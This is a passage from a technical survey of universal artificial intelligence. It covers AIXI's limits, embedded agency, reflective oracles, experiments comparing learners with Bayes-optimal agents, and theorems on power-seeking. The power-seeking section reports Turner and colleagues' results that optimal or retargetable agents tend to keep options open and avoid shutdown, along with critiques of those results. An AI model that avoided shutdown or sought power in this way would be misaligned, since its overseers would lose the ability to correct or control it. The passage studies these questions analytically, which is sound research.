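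Requiring an agent to be limit-computable is sensible but weak. Such an agent may revise its choice of first move after a trillion years of calculation, and nobody could tell beforehand whether it would. Still, programmers can try to approximate a limit-computable agent, which they cannot do for an agent at a higher level.

### When an environment stops

AIXI's environment class includes programs that may stop producing percepts, because no procedure can identify and remove them. The probabilities of the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1, and the definition of value has to account for the missing probability.

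Hutter's 2005 definition of value for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Leike and Hutter show that this can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and is followed by zeros for ever. An agent using this definition takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter recommend counting every reward when it arrives, which favours the first action. This also makes a near-optimal version of AIXI limit-computable, whereas under the older definition it could be one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

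Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying or only reflects that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

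Treating the missing half as ignorance gives the same values if the agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses don't predict, because the lowest possible reward is zero. But a common alternative is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1. Action 2 then appears to give a reward of 2 every time, so the ideal agent chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a hypothesis tends to stop predicting when the agent is likely to die, so the mathematics does not settle which of these agents should be the benchmark.

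### A benchmark with proofs

Hutter's AIXI*tl* is meant as a computable substitute for AIXI, and it limits programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle. Before acting, it searches all formal proofs up to a chosen length for proofs that a program never overestimates its own value. In each cycle, every program with such a proof outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

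Hutter claims that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any agent within these limits whose value has a proof. The proof requirement can lead AIXI*tl* to choose a worse program. If one program is worth 0.9 but can only be proved to be worth at least 0.5, and another is worth 0.6 and can be proved to be, AIXI*tl* follows the second. Hutter's claim also doesn't cover programs that work well for reasons nobody can prove, which may include most learning systems in use.

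Leike's machine that blocks every such proof, which he calls the Gödel prior, exposes a different weakness than the dogmatic prior does. The dogmatic prior changes what the agent believes, whereas the Gödel prior leaves every environment's weight unchanged if arithmetic is consistent, so AIXI behaves as before and only AIXI*tl* fails. A stronger proof system could supply the missing proof, but one could then build another machine that blocks proofs in that system. The construction is contrived and does not suggest that AIXI*tl* would fail on an ordinary machine, but it does show that the guarantee can be empty.

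### An agent outside its own environment class

The proof that AIXI is incomputable also shows why AIXI cannot have an accurate model of another AIXI. Suppose a program for AIXI existed. Leike and Hutter define an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the program would, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent first deviates. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight, say $2^{-200}$.

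AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so its estimate of future reward would sink towards 0. But departing would always be worth at least $2^{-200}$, because the environment would have predicted everything AIXI saw. Once the estimate fell below $2^{-200}$, AIXI would depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program gives AIXI's actions.

Because AIXI is incomputable, its class of environments leaves out any world whose percepts reveal a second AIXI's choices. If two AIXIs meet, each one's prior gives zero weight to its true environment, so the theorems about learning no longer apply. The two may still predict each other well, but this is not guaranteed. AIXI is also not part of the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game who watches the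 screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating the player.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use a similar contrast to describe what the model of an ideal agent leaves out. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can change how it thinks, and its inputs and outputs may not cross a clear boundary.

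Incomputability affects the comparison even when the ideal agent's value is easy to calculate. For example, suppose a robot has 100 units of battery charge and earns a reward of 1 each time it pulls the correct lever. Each pull uses 1 unit of charge, and the robot's program uses 4 more to choose the lever. The robot always chooses correctly, so it makes 20 pulls and earns 20.

What an ideal agent would earn in "the same environment" depends on how much of the robot we replace. An agent that thinks without using any charge makes 100 pulls and earns 100, so the robot, which earns 20, has a regret of 80. If we replace only the robot's choices, and its computer still drains the battery as before, the ideal agent also earns 20 and the regret is 0. If the ideal agent is the best program for this robot, and that program needs 1 unit of thinking per pull, it earns 50 and the regret is 30. The usual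 formulas don't show this ambiguity, because in them the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to how the agent computed them.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct fix is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

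Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment in which the reward is 1 if the agent chooses action 1 and 0 if it chooses action 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1. AIXI's ordinary mixture avoids this problem because the weight it gives this environment never falls below the prior weight, whatever the agent does.

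This happens because a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting both actions and percepts. Suppose one hypothesis predicts the rewards correctly but gives each action a probability of 1/2, while another predicts rewards less well but always gives the next action a probability of 1. After ten steps, the second has gained a factor of 1,024 over the first from its action predictions alone.

The troublesome action sequences are incomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. They also found that rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 partly repairs the problem. Joint AIXI then learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments with an element of chance.

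Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. Their most extreme model treats the agent as a string of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. This would settle the robot's case, since the ideal agent would be the best string to put there, counting all the effects of running it. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

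### Reflective oracles

Another repair keeps the boundary between agent and environment but gives both the same computing power by letting them consult a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle, including about themselves. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom when a program may never produce an output.

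This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle returns "yes" with probability $q$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is below 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always say "yes".
- If $q$ is above 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always say "no".
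- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed.

The third case is the only consistent one. An agent can use the same device to compare two actions. No ordinary program can always detect a tie, but a tie does no harm here because any answer is acceptable.

In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to work on a problem from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each gives some prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in that class the others are using.

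Leike illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other 0. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close enough, then defect for good. This is a strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs are consistent. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the consistency, because the best response is no longer among the strategies the players consider possible.

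With a reflective oracle, the environment class can include every computable strategy as well as the Bayes-optimal ones. AIXI's counterpart in this setting can therefore interact with agents like itself without leaving that class. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary computer can approach the whole construction.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem entirely correctly, and they provide one. In a known game repeated forever, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. If the players don't know the game, they may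 explore too little to converge, but players who use Thompson sampling still do.

The benchmark in these results is an agent that knows the game and the other players' strategies. At the equilibrium, each player earns almost as much as this agent would in its place, but those earnings can still be low. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect earn 0.25 per round instead of the 0.75 they would earn by cooperating, yet neither has any regret given the other's strategy.

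Wyeth and Hutter call the AIXI built on reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. The approach also doesn't solve the problem of the robot's battery, because it still assumes that thinking uses no resources. And the theorem has every player consult the same oracle, which coordinates their beliefs in a way that might not hold for separately built machines.

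### Agents that count themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions. These agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, so an agent's own choice becomes evidence about similar agents.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, the usual theory treats the other player's move as fixed, so defecting always earns more. An agent in the new framework compares what it expects to earn if it cooperates with what it expects to earn if it defects. If it believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $0.75q$ from cooperating and $0.25q + (1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $q$ is above two thirds. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory and have long disputed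 it. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating does not cause the other player to cooperate.

The dispute changes the regret of the two choices against an identical copy:

| Choice of both copies | Reward | Regret if the copy's move stays fixed | Regret if the copy changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Defect | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cooperating is a mistake if the ideal agent replaces only one copy, but defecting is a mistake if it replaces both. The formula for regret does not determine whether to replace one copy or both, because it applies only when the environment's rule stays the same as the policy changes.

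The framework also explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it. Describing two copies of a 10,000-bit program takes little more than 10,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes 20,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours universes with similar agents.

The framework gives up an objective standard. Its agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are connected to those of other agents. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the actions it takes, but an agent that always defects may never find out what would have happened if it had cooperated. A stronger equilibrium uses the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that they will reach it.

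## Experiments that measure the distance to an optimal agent

In a small enough world, experimenters can calculate how much reward an optimal agent would earn and compare a real learner's reward with that. Early experiments ran simplified versions of AIXI on small games. Later ones trained neural networks on many similar tasks and checked whether the networks came to behave like a Bayes-optimal agent.

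### A simplified AIXI on nine small games

Joel Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, and tested it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). The agent uses context tree weighting (CTW) to average over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, instead of considering every computable environment. For each decision, it samples 500 possible futures rather than searching the whole tree, looking between 2 and 12 steps ahead depending on the game.

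The nine games included mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a three-card version of poker and a Pac-Man game in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent had to learn the rules by playing, but someone who already knows them can easily compute the best policy for most of the games.

In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent always repeats rock after winning a round with it, and otherwise chooses at random. A win earns 1 and a loss −1. An agent that answers the repeated rock with paper and plays at random in all other rounds averages 0.10 per round. The informed agent plays scissors in those other rounds and averages 0.25. Against a random move, scissors earns 0 on average, like any other choice, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and every such loss guarantees a win in the next round.

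In the poker game, the best possible average against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. Nobody knew the optimum for Pac-Man, the largest of the games. The experimenters included Pac-Man mainly to show how their agent scales to a harder problem.

Each agent first learned while taking many random actions. At several points the experimenters switched exploration off and recorded the average reward over 5,000 cycles. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two rival learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where they were compared.

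These averages leave out everything the agent lost while it was learning, so they do not measure regret. They can also be too noisy to show how close an agent is to the optimum. Every round of the poker game wins or loses at least one chip, so an average over 5,000 rounds has a standard error of at least 0.014, a quarter of the optimum. The experimenters also chose the memory length, planning depth and amount of exploration separately for each game. The results therefore show what the method can do with suitable settings, which is less than the claim that AIXI does well everywhere without such tuning.

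### Running the informed agent with a limited search

One experiment in *AIXIjs* compares three agents in a ten-by-ten grid with walls and a single dispenser, which gives a reward with probability 0.75. The first follows the optimal policy. The second is the informed agent, AIμ, which knows the grid but plans by sampling a limited number of futures. The third is a Bayesian learner that plans in the same way but has to find the dispenser.

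This arrangement separates two causes of poor performance. AIμ falls short of the optimal policy only because its search is limited. The learner's further shortfall comes mainly from not knowing where the dispenser is. When AIμ samples very few futures per decision, it never reaches the dispenser, even though its model of the grid is perfect. An experimenter who used this agent instead of the true optimum as the benchmark could conclude that a learner had almost no regret.

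Thompson sampling did badly here. In 50 runs that differed only in their random seed, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps, whereas the Bayesian learner started earning reward much sooner. Thompson sampling still did better than the standard Q-learning algorithm with random exploration. The Bayesian learner's performance also depended on its prior. One version treated the cells as independent, so finding the only dispenser did not make it expect fewer dispensers elsewhere. It kept exploring and earned less than a version that knew there was only one.

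In another comparison, the Bayesian learner earned much less reward than two agents that seek information instead of reward. Aslanides, who wrote the software, had no good explanation for this. An exact Bayes-optimal agent can earn less than a rival in one grid, although no rival can earn more on average over the agent's own prior. The result may therefore be due to this grid or to the approximate planning, and runs on a single grid cannot distinguish the two explanations.

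### Networks that learn to act like a Bayesian

Experimenters have also trained networks without programming Bayes' rule into them. In meta-training, each episode presents a new task drawn from a fixed distribution, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many episodes. Once the weights are frozen, the network can learn about a new task only through its memory of the current episode. A network that earned the highest possible average score over the training tasks would, by definition, act like the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the task distribution.

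In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks learn to behave optimally. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. For every task, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested them on 500 episodes. They compared the networks with the exact Bayesian predictor on the prediction tasks and with an agent that follows Gittins's method on the bandits. The trained networks behaved almost identically to these optimal agents.

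In one of the bandits, each arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Over 20 pulls, the informed agent would earn 13.3 on average and random choice would earn 10. The Bayes-optimal agent would earn somewhere between the two, and the networks earned about as much as it would. They still had regret against the informed agent, but a better learner with the same prior could have avoided almost none of it.

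Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. For a simple bandit, a Bayesian agent needs to store only how often each arm has given a reward and how often it has not. They trained a second network to translate the trained agent's internal state into the Bayesian agent's records, and it did so very well. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the trained networks store more than they need. For example, a Bayesian predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may not be.

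The experimenters claim Bayes-optimal behaviour only where the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. Networks with too little memory could not perform optimally. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment does not show how the networks would perform on tasks from a different distribution.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used much larger classes of sequences. In one experiment, each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, up to 24. The exact Bayes-optimal predictor for these sequences is CTW, the method MC-AIXI-CTW uses to predict. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 bits, repeated the training three times for each design and size, and tested on 6,000 new sequences. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM (an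 older type of network that carries a running memory from step to step) both matched CTW.

On test sequences four times as long, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. CTW works equally well at any length. The networks had learned to reproduce CTW's predictions under their training conditions, but had not learned a method that works in general.

The most ambitious experiment used the outputs of random programs, each of which ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Solomonoff induction is the natural comparison, but nobody can compute it, so the experimenters used an upper limit on its loss. Solomonoff's mixture gives a sequence at least the weight of any program that prints it, so if a known program has weight $2^{-60}$, Solomonoff induction loses at most 60 bits on that program's output.

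All the networks lost less than this limit on average. That is an achievement, because the limit is calculated using the program that generated the sequence, which the networks are not given. But it does not show how close they came to Solomonoff induction. If a network loses 50 bits where the limit is 60, Solomonoff induction might lose 49 or 20. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit "rather loose", and they do not claim that their networks are universal predictors. Training on random programs also improved accuracy on other tasks, such as reversing a string, but only slightly for the Transformers.

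Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this line of work. The review contains no new experiments, but it defines the quantity that experimenters would like to measure. After a history $x_{<t}$, the amortization gap is

$$\Delta(x_{<t}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

which is the extra loss to expect from using the network's prediction $\pi_\theta$ in place of the exact Bayesian prediction $\xi$. It can arise because the network is too small, because it had too little training data, or because training did not find the best weights.

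The gap can be tiny where the exact prediction is available. In an earlier experiment covered by the review, networks predicted bits whose probability of being 1 changed abruptly at unknown times. Over 256 bits, their total loss differed from the exact predictor's by on the order of 0.01 nats. A difference of 0.01 nats means that the networks gave a typical sequence about 1 per cent less probability than the exact predictor did.

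Training on the right class of sequences does not guarantee such a result. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) builds a computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction from 177,591 programs, which show only 3,945 distinct behaviours within 40 symbols. A network trained on samples from the same class did 112.4 bits worse than the KT code, a simple method designed for sequences whose symbols do not depend on one another. The network was still falling behind by 5.1 bits per step, so it typically gave the next symbol about 1/34 of the probability that the KT code did. This is strong evidence against that network, but it does not show that networks in general cannot do better, because a badly trained network would produce the same figures.

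### Failures that an average hides

Even a very small average gap does not show that a network is close to optimal in every environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove this with a construction that is easy to follow for sequences of 256 bits. Suppose the exact Bayesian predictor gives some 20-bit opening a probability of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Now make a copy of the predictor that is identical except that, after this opening, it treats each of the remaining 236 bits as a coin flip. The copy's extra loss, averaged over all sequences, is at most

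$$\frac{236}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002 \text{ bits}.$$

A test on 6,000 random sequences has a more than 99 per cent chance of not including the opening. But in an environment that always starts with that opening and then follows a fixed rule, the copy predicts no better than chance for 92 per cent of the sequence.

Suppose a predictor's average extra loss is $\eta$ bits. Li and Teng show that its extra squared error, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is at most $0.69\,\eta$. In a single environment with prior weight $w$, however, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a weight of one in a million, that is about 10,000 over a long enough run. The bound allows such large errors in rare environments but does not show that trained networks make them. If they do, an average over a few thousand test sequences would be unlikely to reveal it.

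### Language models at the levers

Researchers have also given bandit problems to language models not trained specifically for them. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described the arms to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in a prompt and let the models choose. Their baselines included Thompson sampling and a rule of the same kind as UCB1. In the harder problem, which lasted 100 pulls, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The informed agent earns 60 on average. The average regret is 16 for choosing at random and 20 for always pulling a bad arm.

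The only set-up that produced satisfactory exploration used GPT-4 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarized each arm's results so far. In many runs with other prompts or models, the model stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it.

In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues looked for the causes in Google's small Gemma 2 models. The models settled too soon on whichever arm had done best so far, and they tended to repeat actions that appeared often in the record. They also often chose a different action from the one their own correct reasoning supported. Further training by reinforcement learning increased exploration and reduced these faults. A Bayes-optimal agent also gives up on arms, so a model that does so falls short only if it compares badly with an agent that faces the same problem with the same number of pulls left.

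Genewein and colleagues describe a similar gap between knowledge and action in LMAct, a set of six interactive tasks in which models are given up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations. Leading models of the time could explain how to play perfect tic-tac-toe but did not play it perfectly themselves, and more demonstrations often did not help. According to the review, published in May 2026, performance on interactive tasks was still unreliable early that year.

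None of these studies covers current frontier models. The bandit results are for models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may explore much better, so applying those regret figures to them would be a guess.

Some tests can detect a departure from Bayesian reasoning without calculating the optimum. When the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian's present prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. The review reports that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in language models that were state of the art at the time. Such a test shows that a model is not an exact Bayesian, but it does not measure how much reward or accuracy the model loses as a result.

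### Why the tasks are small

Experiments that measure the distance to an exact optimum use tasks that are small or have a special structure, because otherwise nobody could calculate the optimum. In a bandit with two arms and 20 pulls, there are 10,626 possible records of wins and losses, so a computer can work out the best choice for each. With 20 arms and the same number of pulls, there are about $4 \times 10^{15}$ records. Gittins's method avoids this growth, but it relies on each arm staying unchanged while the agent pulls another. Writing software or running a business has no such structure, and it is unclear what the prior over tasks should be.

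The claim that large networks also come close to optimal behaviour on open-ended tasks is therefore an inference. The successful experiments support it to some extent, since larger networks came closer to the optimum and the same kind of training worked on several classes of sequence. But the failure on longer sequences shows that a match with the optimum can break down outside the training conditions. Li and Teng calculate how much a guarantee weakens when the mix of tasks changes. With $\eta = 0.01$, the average extra squared error is at most 0.007 on the training mix. If the new mix gives some tasks up to a thousand times their training weight, the limit rises to about 28, measured against the ideal predictor for the new mix. The guarantee does not cover tasks that had no weight in training.

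For larger tasks, researchers have to compare learners with something other than an optimal agent. Chinchilla, a language model trained on text, can compress image data to 48.0 per cent of its original size, while the PNG format reduces it to 61.7 per cent, but nobody knows the smallest size that any method could reach.

A score of 100 per cent on a benchmark is not the same as optimal performance. It can be higher than any agent could reliably achieve, as when agents must predict fair coin flips or are scored on the share of poker rounds they win. It can also be too low to separate strong agents. In one set of chess results, the program Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent of the puzzles with 50 milliseconds per move and 100 per cent with 1.5 seconds per position. The puzzle score could barely improve, but Stockfish's tournament rating rose by 224 points.

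A human baseline shows how well some people did under the conditions of a test, but how far they were from the optimum is usually unknown. In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose the human players notice that the opponent repeats rock but never think of losing to it on purpose, and they average 0.10 per round. A program that averages 0.12 would score higher than they did but still earn less than half of the 0.25 available.

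## What facts about optimal agents imply for agents that fall short

Theorists draw conclusions about real agents from facts about ideal ones, even when nobody can measure how far a real agent is from the optimum. Some argue that a real agent cannot do what the ideal agent cannot do. Others argue that a real agent will behave as optimal agents do, or that a design works better the closer it is to the ideal. Some of these inferences are safer than others.

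### Ceilings

An upper limit on performance is the safest result to carry over from an ideal agent to a real one. If no policy can earn more than a certain amount on average, no real agent can either. For example, even the informed agent guesses fair coin flips no better than chance, so nobody can build a machine that reliably predicts them.

A ceiling on an average allows exceptions but limits how common they are. If an agent gets a million tries at the door with the 40-bit password, its success rate averaged over all passwords can be at most just under one in a million. An agent that starts with the right password opens the door at once. But no agent can have a 50% chance or better for more than about two passwords in a million, because its average would then exceed the ceiling. We therefore cannot rely on any agent to open a door whose password someone picked at random.

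The argument assumes that the real agent has the same information and available actions as the ideal one. The ceiling does not apply to a burglar who has watched the owner type the password, or to one who takes the door off its hinges. A theorist listing the available actions may overlook some, such as removing the door.

The ceiling may also be far above what a machine that needs time to compute can achieve. The best program for that machine would give a lower ceiling, but usually nobody knows what that program is.

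An upper limit also doesn't show how close any agent has come to it. If no agent can earn more than 1,000, the limit is the same whether a particular system earns 10 or 999. Treating AIXI as the upper limit on superintelligence has the same weakness.

### Do optimal agents seek power?

A policy can earn almost as much as the optimal one without ever choosing the same action. If one arm of a bandit pays 0.501 on average and the other pays 0.5, the optimal policy always pulls the first arm, but a policy that always pulls the second earns only 0.001 less per pull on average. A theorem about how optimal policies behave may therefore imply nothing about how policies with low regret behave.

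The best-known theorems of this kind are about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They consider an agent in a finite Markov decision process that it can observe completely, and they treat the reward function $R$, which assigns a reward to each state, as unknown. The power of a state $s$ is the average, over possible reward functions, of what an optimal agent could earn after leaving $s$:

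$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}$ is a plain discounted sum, and the fraction in front rescales it to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so that state's power is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is forever or move permanently to one other state, it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

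According to the main theorems, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any one reward function and counting its variants, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose a robot can end up in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, and all the rewards differ. Shutdown has the highest reward in one of every 1,000 variants, and in the rest, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being shut down.

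This count works only if the environment has a suitable symmetry. For an arbitrary discount rate, the options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other. Irregular chance events can easily break this strict condition. The condition is easier to meet when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the situations in which it can remain indefinitely matter. The theorem for that case concerns where the agent ends up. A robot may pass through a state it tends not to stay in, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also say they do not yet understand formally when such an agent would take power from others.

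Counting variants also does not show how likely each one is, because designers do not assign rewards to states at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined a related question using goals drawn at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that such biases give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

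### Agents that are not optimal

Critics can also object that trained systems are not optimal, and Turner and colleagues agree that even superhuman learned policies rarely are. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the comparison of power to policies within a margin of optimal. In the example above, the state with two options has 1/6 more power than shutdown. Suboptimal policies lose nothing after shutdown, because there is nothing left to choose, so the state with two options still has more power as long as they lose less than 1/6 there on the same scale. This compares only what the agent could achieve from each state and does not show which state it would go to.

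*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If $n$ such rearrangements exist and never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

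In their example, a simplified Pac-Man game, Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. The table counts how many of the six make each result more likely.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
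| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose any ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. An agent that minimizes utility has the same tendency to survive as one that maximizes it. The agent that picks an ending at random has no goal, but it usually survives because two of the three endings require survival. A tendency to seek power in this sense is therefore not evidence of a motive.

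The agent needs enough skill to bring about the ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. They note that the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward can't send it elsewhere. A learner that can explore three more rooms is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword.

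Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful general method has to produce whatever behaviour the designer rewards. They describe the step from there to real-world systems as speculation. That step also depends on how training works, since rewards change a network's behaviour during training but don't guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. The extended theorem overcomes the objection that real agents are not optimal, provided they are competent and retargetable, but it still counts settings without estimating how likely designers are to use them.

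### What low regret reveals about an agent's knowledge

Some theorems assume only that an agent's regret is limited, so they apply directly to agents that fall short. Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what there.

Their proof recovers this knowledge by watching how the agent's choices change. Suppose a machine labels sealed boxes "full" or "empty" and earns 1 for each correct label. Twenty per cent of the boxes are full, but the experimenter does not know this. The experimenter tells the machine that someone will swap each box for a full one with probability $q$. The share of full boxes is then $q + 0.2(1-q)$, which reaches one half at $q = 0.375$. As the experimenter raises $q$, an optimal machine switches from "empty" to "full" at that point. The experimenter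 then solves $q + (1-q)y = 0.5$ for the original share $y$ and gets 0.2.

If the machine is allowed a regret of up to 0.05 per box, it can switch anywhere between $q = 0.344$ and $q = 0.406$. The experimenter's estimate then lies between 0.158 and 0.238. Halving the permitted regret roughly halves the error. The experimenter can also find out which other variables affect the contents of the boxes by changing them and checking whether the switching point moves.

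The general theorem requires the agent's expected utility to be within $\delta$ of the best possible after every change that alters a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on other variables, or that applies several such rules at random. The error in the recovered causal model is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, although the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

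The theorem holds for almost all environments of one narrow type, in which the agent makes a single decision that does not change the parts of the world that determine its reward. This type includes labelling images but not navigating a building.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They assume a finite, fully observed environment whose rules don't change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

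Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability $p$. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have the action succeed at most $k$ times in 50 tries, or it can press button B and then have the action succeed more than $k$ times. The first press commits the agent to one route. As $k$ rises from 0 to 50, an optimal agent switches from B to A when A becomes the likelier route to succeed. For $p = 0.3$, the switch comes at $k = 15$, which gives an estimate of 15/50. In general the error is at most

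$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

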